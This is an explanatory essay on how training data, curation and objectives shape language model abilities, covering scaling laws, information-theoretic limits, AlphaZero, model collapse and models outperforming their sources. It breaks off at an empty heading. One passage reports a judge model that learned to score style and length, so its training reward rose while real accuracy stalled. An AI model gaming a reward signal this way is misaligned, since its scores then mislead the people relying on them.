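# How data quality, curation and training objectives contribute to what AI models can do

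## What data quality, curation and training objectives are

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next, adds one of the likely words, and predicts again. This is how it produces an answer, an essay or computer code. Developers don't write the rules behind these predictions by hand. They collect a very large body of text, called the corpus, choose which parts to use, and run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve. The model's abilities come from the text, the selection and the procedure, but people disagree about how much each contributes. One popular position is that a model can never be better than its data, but judging that claim requires definitions of "better" and "data".

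### From corpus to benchmark

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or parts of words; a 12-word German example in the book comes to 27 tokens. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters and learn from trillions of tokens. Most open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

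In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model only predicts the next token of the corpus. But completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes some knowledge of Virginia Woolf, so a model learns a great deal as its predictions improve.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) shows the whole sequence. In it, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence document six models together with their data and code. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters and uses about 23.6 billion of them for each token. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Next, in mid-training, the team kept the next-token task but used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with longer documents and more worked reasoning.

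Post-training changes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. The usual remedy is instruction tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as further training on a dataset of instructions and suitable responses. The K2 Team began instead with reinforcement learning. Its model attempted tasks in a software sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user. A verifier, meaning anything outside the model that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, scored each outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team did this separately for five domains, merged the five models into one, and finished by training it on demonstrations aimed at the remaining gaps.

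Throughout, developers test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They can also use benchmarks to choose training data. The K2 Team chose its pretraining data mixture by predicting how full-scale models trained on different mixtures would score on benchmarks.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOPs. A common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. By this estimate, pretraining the largest K2 model took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOPs (6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion), counting only the parameters in use for each token. Mid-training added about an eighth of that amount.

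### The loss and its scaling law

A training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the model to minimise or maximise. In pretraining, it is the cross-entropy loss. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token when predicting what came next, and the cross-entropy loss is the average over all the tokens in the corpus. If "So long and thanks for" continues with "all", the model above has a loss of −ln 0.44 = 0.82 on that word. If the next word were "that", the loss would be 2.53.

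Suppose that in the corpus the phrase continues with "all" 80% of the time and with "the" the other 20%. The model's average loss on that word is then 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 1.11 = 0.88. The lowest average loss possible for a model given only these words is 0.50, which it gets by assigning "all" a probability of 0.8 and "the" 0.2. This 0.50 is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that training can't remove. The remaining 0.38 comes from the model's inaccurate probabilities. A model therefore minimizes its loss by matching the frequencies in the corpus, whether or not the most frequent continuation is true.

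Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. Such a formula is a scaling law:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor on that kind of text, and should correspond to the entropy of that text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, because the model is trained on only a sample of all possible text and updated a limited number of times. A, B and the exponents α and β are fitted, and the exponents set how fast each added loss shrinks.

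The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and found a much better fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The predictions below use these constants for Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built to test their findings, and for Gopher, an earlier model with about the same compute.

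| | Parameters | Tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The gap of 0.026 is small, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

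Researchers disagree about how seriously to take E. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) favours a formula in which E can be close to zero, because a long enough stretch of text is nearly always unique and so has only one continuation in the corpus. That argument seems too broad, since it would also apply to a long record of coin tosses, which is unique even though nobody can predict the next toss. Still, fitted values of E do vary. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) obtained values from 0.05 to 0.50 for five differently filtered versions of web text. It is safer to treat E as a fitted constant than as a measured limit.

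### Data quality

Data quality is how much a piece of data helps a model towards a stated goal, and it is undefined without such a goal. It can be measured by adding the piece while keeping the model, the rest of the corpus and the compute fixed, and seeing how much the score on the goal changes.

In practice people often work from a checklist instead. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) instructs a language model to look for faults in pretraining text, and describes good text as natural, informative, accurate, clean and safe. This is a sensible guess about what helps a general-purpose model, but which data is good depends on what the model is for. A forum of conspiracy theorists is poor data for a model meant to answer questions about vaccines or the moon landings, because next-token training on it makes false answers more probable. For a model meant to recognise conspiracy theories, the same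 pages are close to ideal, and an accurate encyclopedia would be a bad substitute.

Whether a filter improves the quality of training data can depend on what one wants the model to do well. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) studies the classifiers that developers use to pick good web pages out of a raw crawl. Such a classifier learns from equal numbers of documents from a trusted collection and from the crawl, junk included. In the paper's experiments, models trained on strictly filtered text generally did better on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. With some trusted collections, though, the same models were worse at predicting the collection's own text than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

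Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue by contrast that one can compare the learnable content of data without naming a task. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited compute can extract from a dataset. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve during training and its final level. A configuration file full of random keys scores low, because there is hardly anything in it to learn, while the inner workings of an algorithm score high. They find that epiplexity tracks performance on new tasks. However, it measures only how much there is to learn. The conspiracy forum presumably contains plenty of learnable structure, and they are explicit that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at any specific task.

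Quantity is D in the scaling law, though some researchers now include a quality factor in the same term, as in *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025). Ardalani and colleagues trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text and found that a dataset that gives better results than another at a small scale may give worse results at a larger one. A quality ranking therefore holds only for a given training budget and goal.

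Diversity is a property of a collection, not of a single document. Each of a thousand copies of an excellent proof would score well on a checklist, but together they would make a nearly useless corpus. By the definition above, even the second copy adds little, because the rest of the corpus already contains it. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) accordingly treats quality and diversity as separate things to balance when selecting text. For the same reason, Nait Saada and colleagues recommend small trusted collections more as guides for a filter than as pretraining text.

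### Curation

After a developer collects text, curation determines which of it the model sees, in what form and how often. *Olmo 3* (2025), which introduces an open model, released both a pool of 9 trillion tokens and the 6-trillion-token mix used for pretraining. The developers had already cleaned the pool, so the 9 trillion figure reflects some curation.

Developers curate data by filtering out documents, and also by reweighting sources, which means using some more heavily than others. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, trained Chinchilla on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only 13% of their GitHub code. Developers also rewrite text or have a model produce new text. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic in this sense.

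Training minimises a weighted sum of losses, Σ w(x) ℓ(x), where ℓ(x) is the loss on document x and w(x) is the weight given to that document. The objective determines ℓ, while curation determines the documents and their weights. Filtering a document out means giving it a weight of zero. A developer can therefore change what a model is good for through curation alone, without changing ℓ.

A filter that favours exam-like text can improve a model's exam results without changing the training objective. In one of their runs, Nait Saada and colleagues used about 2,250 ARC-Easy questions as the trusted collection, so the filter gave the highest scores to web pages that resembled science exam questions. Of all the collections they tried, this one produced the best accuracy on ARC-Easy. The objective was next-token prediction throughout, so the aim of doing well on school science came from the filter.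 This need not be cheating, since the selected pages are not the exam questions, but a high score is then weaker evidence of abilities that the exam does not cover.

### The objective and the goal

A training objective is the number that designers choose for training to optimize, and it may not fully capture their goal, such as a truthful and helpful assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". If "he" usually follows "The professor said that" in the corpus, a model lowers its loss by associating professors with men, whether or not anyone wanted that association.

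In pretraining, the dataset stays fixed while the model trains on the objective. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each a pair (D, J), which one can read as a dataset and an objective. This notation fits reinforcement learning less well, because D depends on J. The objective is the expected reward of the model's own attempts, and each update changes the model that produces the next batch. People still choose the problems and the verifier, which is a kind of curation, but they don't select the attempts in advance.

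Reinforcement learning can fail through "entropy collapse", in which a model's outputs lose their variety and leave training with little to compare. This happened when the K2 Team applied its reinforcement learning recipe for mathematics to its smallest model late in mid-training. The team worked around this by alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.

### Limits, margins and past progress

People who argue over whether data or method accounts for a model's success often confuse three questions: what limits the model, what small change would improve it most, and what explains the progress already made. The answers can be very different, as with Gopher and Chinchilla.

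Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00, of which 1.82 is E, the part that no increase in parameters or tokens can reduce. E is therefore the lower limit on loss when predicting this kind of text. The choice between adding parameters and adding tokens depends on the rest of the loss. Doubling Gopher's tokens would have cut its predicted loss by 0.030, while doubling its parameters would have cut it by 0.011 for the same compute, so more text would have helped nearly three times as much. For Chinchilla, either doubling would cut the predicted loss by about 0.017. Chinchilla does better than Gopher because training on more text lowered the predicted loss by 0.057, which outweighs the 0.031 added by using a smaller model.

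Data quality plays little part in that last explanation, because the two models learned from nearly the same mixture of sources. Quality may still have limited both models, and better text might have helped them more than any other available change, but comparing two models trained on such similar data can't show whether either is true.

Another difficulty in explaining past progress is that dividing up a gain assumes its parts add. They do in the basic scaling law, where extra text is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) checked this against a grid of 404 training runs and found that extra text is generally worth more to a larger model. They propose raising the sum of the two penalties to a power, (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E, so that the value of extra text depends on model size. On their own set of runs, this cut the average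 error for the largest held-out models from 5.17% to 0.70%, but on the 404-run grid the same error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%.

If a larger model and more data each make the other more useful, the credit each gets for an improvement depends on which is counted first, because the one counted second also gets the joint gain from having both. A statement such as "half of the improvement came from data" therefore needs a rule for dividing the joint gain. The same is true of compute multipliers, which express an improved method by how many times less compute it needs for the same result.

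## The argument that a model cannot be better than its data

"Garbage in, garbage out" is an old saying among programmers: bad input produces bad output, however good the program. People who apply it to language models often mean only that a model trained on the web will write like the web. That is easy to answer, because a developer can choose better pages. A stronger argument borrows from information theory:

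1. A trained model depends on the world only through its data.
2. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
3. The information a model has about the world limits how good the model can be.
4. So the data set a ceiling, and no training method can lift a model above it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the claim about processing is a theorem. The argument therefore holds only if models have no contact with the world except through their data, and if information, as the theorem defines it, is what makes a model good.

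### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns a chain of three things, X → D → Z. Here X is the part of the world that matters for some task, D is the data and Z is the trained model. The arrows mean that Z depends on X only by way of D. Mutual information, written I(X;Z), is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. The data processing inequality is

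I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin (X). A witness writes down the result and gets it right 90% of the time (D). A clerk then copies the note, with a 10% chance of miscopying it (Z). The note carries 0.53 bits about the toss. The copy is right only 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A perfect clerk would preserve all 0.53 bits, but no clerk could do better, because the clerk never saw the coin.

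Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z together carry about X splits in two ways:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The term I(X;Z|D) is the information about X that the model would add for someone who already had the data. In a chain like this one it is zero, so I(X;Z) equals I(X;D) minus I(X;D|Z). The subtracted term is the information about X that training lost, and it can't be negative. Random choices during training, such as the order of the documents, don't add information about X, since they have nothing to do with it.

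However, D is the whole corpus. Three independent witnesses to the same toss give more information together than any one of them does alone, so a model can outperform each individual source it learned from without violating the inequality.

### Closed and open pipelines

Plain pretraining on a fixed corpus fits the chain well. Much of later training does not, because something besides the corpus influences the result. Li and colleagues call this an external signal, S. It affects which of the model's outputs training keeps or strengthens, and the model's own output distribution does not determine it. Their examples include proof checkers, software tests, environments in which a model acts, and judges or scoring rubrics that stay fixed while the model changes. With such a signal the bound becomes

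I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

They call a pipeline information-open if the last term is positive, meaning that the signal contains information about the task that the data do not, and closed otherwise. For example, if a model writes a hundred versions of a sorting program and a computer times them, the timings show which version is fastest on that machine, a fact that may not be in any document in the corpus. Random sampling produces the different versions, and the timings determine which one is selected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works the same way.

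A judge model in their own work went wrong because it had no outside signal. It had to infer a user's requirements from a conversation and decide whether responses met them, and each round of training used the model's own earlier verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses had not changed and each critique still looked reasonable. They report this as an observation from ongoing work and give no figures, but it is what one would expect from the inequality.

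A model can still learn the wrong thing from an open pipeline. In the training data for another judge, the correct solutions all came from one family of models and the incorrect ones from another, which wrote more tersely. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and rebalancing the sources fixed the problem. The extra term in the bound is therefore an upper limit on what a signal can contribute, and a badly designed signal may contribute much less.

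A defender of the original argument could count external signals as data. This would preserve the premise, but the ceiling may then be very high, because the data would include every result a test suite could give, even for programs that nobody has ever written.

The criterion also works poorly for one of its main examples, the proof checker. If the corpus includes the rules of logic, it already determines whether a proposed proof is valid. The checker's verdict then adds no information in Shannon's sense, and I(X;S|D) is zero. Read literally, the definition makes this pipeline closed, even though proof checkers are among the most useful signals available. This happens because Shannon's measure describes an observer who has already worked out every consequence of the data, which no real model has done.

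### Information for a learner with limited computing

Finzi and colleagues base their measure, epiplexity, on this gap. They start from three apparent paradoxes, in each of which a standard result of information theory seems to conflict with practice.

One paradox is that deterministic processing cannot create information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms and synthetic data can improve models. Another is that the total information in a dataset doesn't depend on the order of its parts, yet language models predict English better from left to right than in reverse. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. The third is that, in theory, a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them. But a crime writer can pick the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, while a model that predicts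 the name at the end has to reason from the clues, a skill the writer may never have used.

Their definition takes every program that can generate data like X and compute its probability within a time limit T. Among these, P* is the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, |P*|, and the second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. For a long series of coin tosses, the best program is very short and gives heads and tails equal odds, so epiplexity is close to zero and entropy is high. For a series that strictly alternates between heads and tails, both are low.

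A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long string, shows why the time limit matters. If the seed has 256 bits and the output a million, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy. An observer who can't break the generator in the time allowed sees nearly a million bits of randomness and almost no structure. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure generators exist. A deterministic program can therefore create information for a time-limited observer, although the information in this example is randomness and isn't useful.

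Nobody can search through all programs, so they estimate epiplexity from the training of a neural network. If P_i is the model just before it trains on item Z_i, and P_M is the final model, the rough estimate mentioned earlier, the area above the final loss, is

Σ [log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)]

If the losses on four successive items were 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the final model's loss were 2 bits on each, the estimate would be 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. Random data score low because the loss never falls, and trivial data score low because it falls at once. The estimate is not a rigorous bound. A more careful method, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs and is two to ten times slower, typically gives values several times smaller but mostly similar rankings, so it makes sense to trust the rankings more than the numbers. *Compositional Objectives*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that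 neither method gives a low-compute signal that training could optimise directly.

One experiment used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The team ran a rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, trained language models to predict the final row from the first, and measured entropy and epiplexity for 100 million tokens of final rows. With rule 15, which gives repeating patterns, the loss quickly reached its minimum and epiplexity was low. With rule 30 the loss did not fall, so entropy was high and there was no epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling as compute increased, and epiplexity was high. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the three rules, and the structure that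 the models learned from rule 54 came from running it.

In another experiment relevant to the crime-writer case, the team ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. The loss settled at one bit for each hidden cell, the lowest possible value, and the compute needed to get there grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is consistent with the model trying every possible setting of the hidden cells (32 settings when five are hidden) and discarding those that the output contradicts. The model had learned to work backwards from the output, although the program that made the data only ran the rule forwards and deleted some cells.

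These are small, artificial datasets, and the theory proves less than the experiments suggest. The existence theorem guarantees only that epiplexity can grow at least logarithmically with the length of the data, which is a very modest amount. The team considers it likely, but has not proved in general, that a short program can produce data with far more learnable structure than the program's own length. More structure is also not always better. When models trained on rule 54 had enough compute to write out intermediate steps, they switched to what was probably plain simulation, and epiplexity dropped abruptly.

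Still, the results weaken the premise that a model's information limits its quality, though the premise can hold for perfect reasoners. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) likewise accepts that deterministic processing adds no Shannon entropy, but notes that such processing can make hidden structure explicit for a limited observer. The premise is a reason to expect progress to stop only if models have already extracted most of what their data imply, and the theorem does not show that they have.

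### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AI program AlphaZero is hard to reconcile with the argument because it learned chess without any human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report that they gave it the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games, and a board representation based on them. They also gave it the typical number of legal moves, which determined how much randomness to add, and a maximum game length. They gave it no opening book or table of piece values.

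AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. At first both are random. Before each move, a search runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules give the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

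(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's initial ones. The network learns to make those choices directly, so the next search starts from better move probabilities.

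AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, generated on 5,000 specialised chips. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer championship and relied on features designed by experts. In a 100-game match at one minute a move, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also discovered each of the 12 most common human openings for itself.

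AlphaZero seems to have learned concepts as well as moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that many human chess concepts can be detected in its internal activity. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games also have features that human games lack, and that four leading grandmasters did better on test positions after studying concepts drawn from it. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that at least some of this knowledge was new to people.

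None of this violates the data processing inequality. The rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play, so if the rules are the data, the argument allows a model to play perfectly. If the data are human games, the argument does not hold, because AlphaZero used none and still became superhuman. Nor does it hold if the data are AlphaZero's own games, because the earliest were close to random and it ended up playing far better. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules fit into a few hundred bytes, while the network has tens of millions of parameters. With unlimited computing power, a short program could find the best move by checking every continuation. AlphaZero could not do that, so it learned a large body of approximate knowledge instead.

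How widely the example applies depends on how many subjects resemble chess. A computer can simulate chess exactly and score every finished game. Mathematics and parts of programming come close to this, but medicine does not, because nobody has a complete set of rules for calculating how a patient will respond to a new drug.

### Facts the data do not determine

The argument holds completely for a four-digit code that someone picks at random and never writes down. No corpus contains any information about the code, so I(X;D) is zero, and so is I(X;Z). A model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, and a larger network or a longer chain of reasoning won't change those odds.

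Most missing facts are related to information that the corpus does contain. A corpus that ends a week before an election does not include the result, but it probably includes polls, which a model can use to improve its prediction up to a point. If every source repeats the same false date and nothing else in the corpus conflicts with it, a model has no basis for correcting the error. In either case, doing better requires new information, such as a measurement, a search result or an answer from somebody who knows.

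### Training on a model's own output

The argument also holds for a model trained repeatedly on its own unchecked output. The chain is then X → Z₁ → D₁ → Z₂, where the first model (Z₁) generates the training data (D₁) for the second (Z₂). Each new model can at best preserve the information about the world that its predecessor had.

In practice some of that knowledge disappears, starting with rare things. Suppose a phrase occurs in one document in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand new documents. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a successor trained only on those documents has no evidence that the phrase exists.

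Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. The term dates from 2023, and the best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The group's early experiments kept the amount of data constant and trained each new model only on data generated by the previous one. This process discards the original data after one step, which a developer has no obvious reason to do.

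Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared that procedure with one that keeps all the earlier data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size for training the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on held-out stories rose with each generation, and by the eighth a 125-million-parameter model was producing words like "possibilitant". The loss stayed level or fell if the new stories were added to the old ones instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping the original data protected the models even though that data was itself synthetic.

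The team also proved the difference for linear regression, in which each generation fits a straight line to data produced by the previous one. If every generation learns only from the newest data, the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. If the data accumulate, the noise from generation i affects only a fraction 1/i of the total data and contributes 1/i² to the squared error. The error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first model's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. Its middle column is for a synthetic dataset that grows as fast as the accumulated one but leaves out the original data.

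| Generation | Newest data only | Growing, all synthetic (approximate) | Original plus all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression. The result describes the image experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues less well. In those experiments, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and the generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses.

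*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in real data generally fails to prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as "collapse". That paper tests whether training on a mixture gives worse results than training on the same amount of purely real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues test whether the error grows without limit. A model whose error settles at 1.64 times the original is worse but not useless.

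It is also unclear how much real data is enough. When each generation's synthetic data is added to the existing data, only 1% of the total is original by generation 100, and that share keeps falling towards zero, yet the error stays bounded. *Position* (2025) therefore argues that a constant share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model when synthetic data replaces real data, but adds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), however, cites evidence that small fixed proportions are not enough, and treats the required amount as an open problem. A single safe percentage seems unlikely, because the amount needed depends heavily on whether the old data is kept and how much the synthetic text differs from it.

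Accumulating data prevents runaway decline, but in the linear model no later generation performs better than the first. This is consistent with the inequality, because a model's unchecked output adds no information about the world. The falling loss on the stories doesn't contradict the inequality, because later models trained for longer on the larger accumulated datasets and may have extracted more from the original stories. Testing outputs before training on them is a different procedure, since the test can supply information from outside the model. Having a model rewrite real documents is also different, since each rewrite starts from text the model did not invent.

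### The version that survives

A model cannot have information about the world that doesn't follow from its data or some external signal. This limit is much weaker than the claim that a model cannot be better than its data. It allows a model to surpass the best document in its data and the people who wrote the documents, as long as what it learns follows from what it received and it has enough computing power to work it out.

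A better method or more computing may be enough to fix a weakness in a model if the missing answer follows from material the model already has, as a chess move or a theorem does. Other answers, such as an unrecorded date or the effect of an untested drug, require someone to collect new information.

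## How a model can outperform every source it learned from

The data processing inequality leaves room for a model to do better than everyone who wrote its data, but it gives no guide to when this happens. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the outcome its name and a definition. Suppose that k experts answer questions, where "expert" covers anyone who contributes text, however ignorant. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x), and a reward r(x,y) scores the answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(f) is the average reward over a set of test questions. A model h that learned from the experts' answers transcends them if

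R(h) > max_i R(f_i)

The model is compared with the best single expert over the whole test, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test. A chatbot can outscore every doctor and every lawyer on an exam that covers both medicine and law, even if it knows less medicine than any of the doctors.

A model that perfectly imitates its experts cannot outperform the best of them if every expert answers each question equally often. It gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities, so its score is the average of theirs. If it learned from three experts who score 60%, 70% and 80%, it scores 70%.

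*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the best expert it learned from. In denoising, the experts' errors cancel out. In selection, the model follows whichever expert knows the subject. In generalisation, it combines knowledge from several experts to answer questions that none of them could answer.

### Denoising

Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more such voters are added.

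Sampling from a language model at a low temperature has much the same effect as taking a vote among the experts it learned from. Temperature, τ, controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers. It works by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, it is right 70% of the time at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5 it is right 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of the time, and at τ = 0.1 over 99.9%. As τ approaches zero, the model almost always gives the answer that was most common among the experts.

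A model that gives the most common answer in its training data will be right whenever the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most of the answers are wrong. Suppose that ten experts each know a different one of ten subjects and guess at random among ten possible answers on the other nine. The right answer to any question then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, and each wrong answer has a probability of 9%. Every expert scores 19% overall, while a model trained on all their answers scores 100% at a temperature near zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform all its sources in cases like this, and also when it learns from a single expert who makes random slips, since the slips differ from one occasion to the next.

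One test of the idea used chess models with 50 million parameters, which learned to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One learned only from games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. Each model then played 300 games against weak settings of the chess program Stockfish to determine its own rating.

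At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed 1,500. The first two models' gains over their players depended on low temperature, as the theory predicts. For the model limited to players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that errors cancel out, because beginners play many sensible moves and then blunder, and different beginners blunder in different ways.

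Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. Moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose, though comparing three datasets can't establish the cause. They also stress that removing errors isn't evidence of new ideas. AlphaZero went much further because it had the rules and used search to improve on its own moves, while these models could only imitate.

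Abreu and colleagues ran a more controlled test with about 54,500 invented facts, which could not have appeared in pretraining data. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the others, in which one name was replaced by another of the same type. The team trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to the experts' 20%.

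For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right name and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right name is the most common answer. Choosing the most common answer would fail badly on yes-or-no questions, because all 80 would give the same wrong answer.

### Selection

People don't write equally often about every subject, and this can help a model even without a low temperature. For two experts a and b, let g(a|x) be the share of the text on question x that comes from a, and let r_x(a) be a's average reward on that question. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model that imitates the mixture can transcend both experts only if

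E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Each expert must tend to write more on topics where they are better than the other. Suppose a doctor wrote 80% of the medical text in a corpus and a lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text, and the test is half medicine and half law.

| | Doctor | Lawyer | Model that imitates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Law | 40% | 90% | 80% |
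| Whole test | 65% | 65% | 80% |

The model's score on medicine is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, or 80%. The product in the theorem is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for both subjects. If the doctor and the lawyer had each written half the text on each subject, the product would be zero and the model would score 65%. If each had written 80% of the text on the other's subject, the model would score 50%.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time on both subjects, while the lawyer is right 40% of the time on medicine and 80% on law. Their shares of the text are the same as before. The expectation is still positive, at 0.12, but the model scores 81%, below the doctor's 90%.

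In their selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 clusters and varied how well each expert knew each cluster. An expert with probability s of being right about a cluster mentioned a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α), so an expert with a 10% chance of being right mentioned such facts 10% of the time at α = 1 and 28% of the time at α = 0.8. The model's accuracy rose with α. With enough experts it came close to 100%, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts.

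Real corpora probably satisfy the condition for some subjects but not others. Few people write about chip design unless they work on it, but many people without expertise write about diets and vaccines.

### Generalisation

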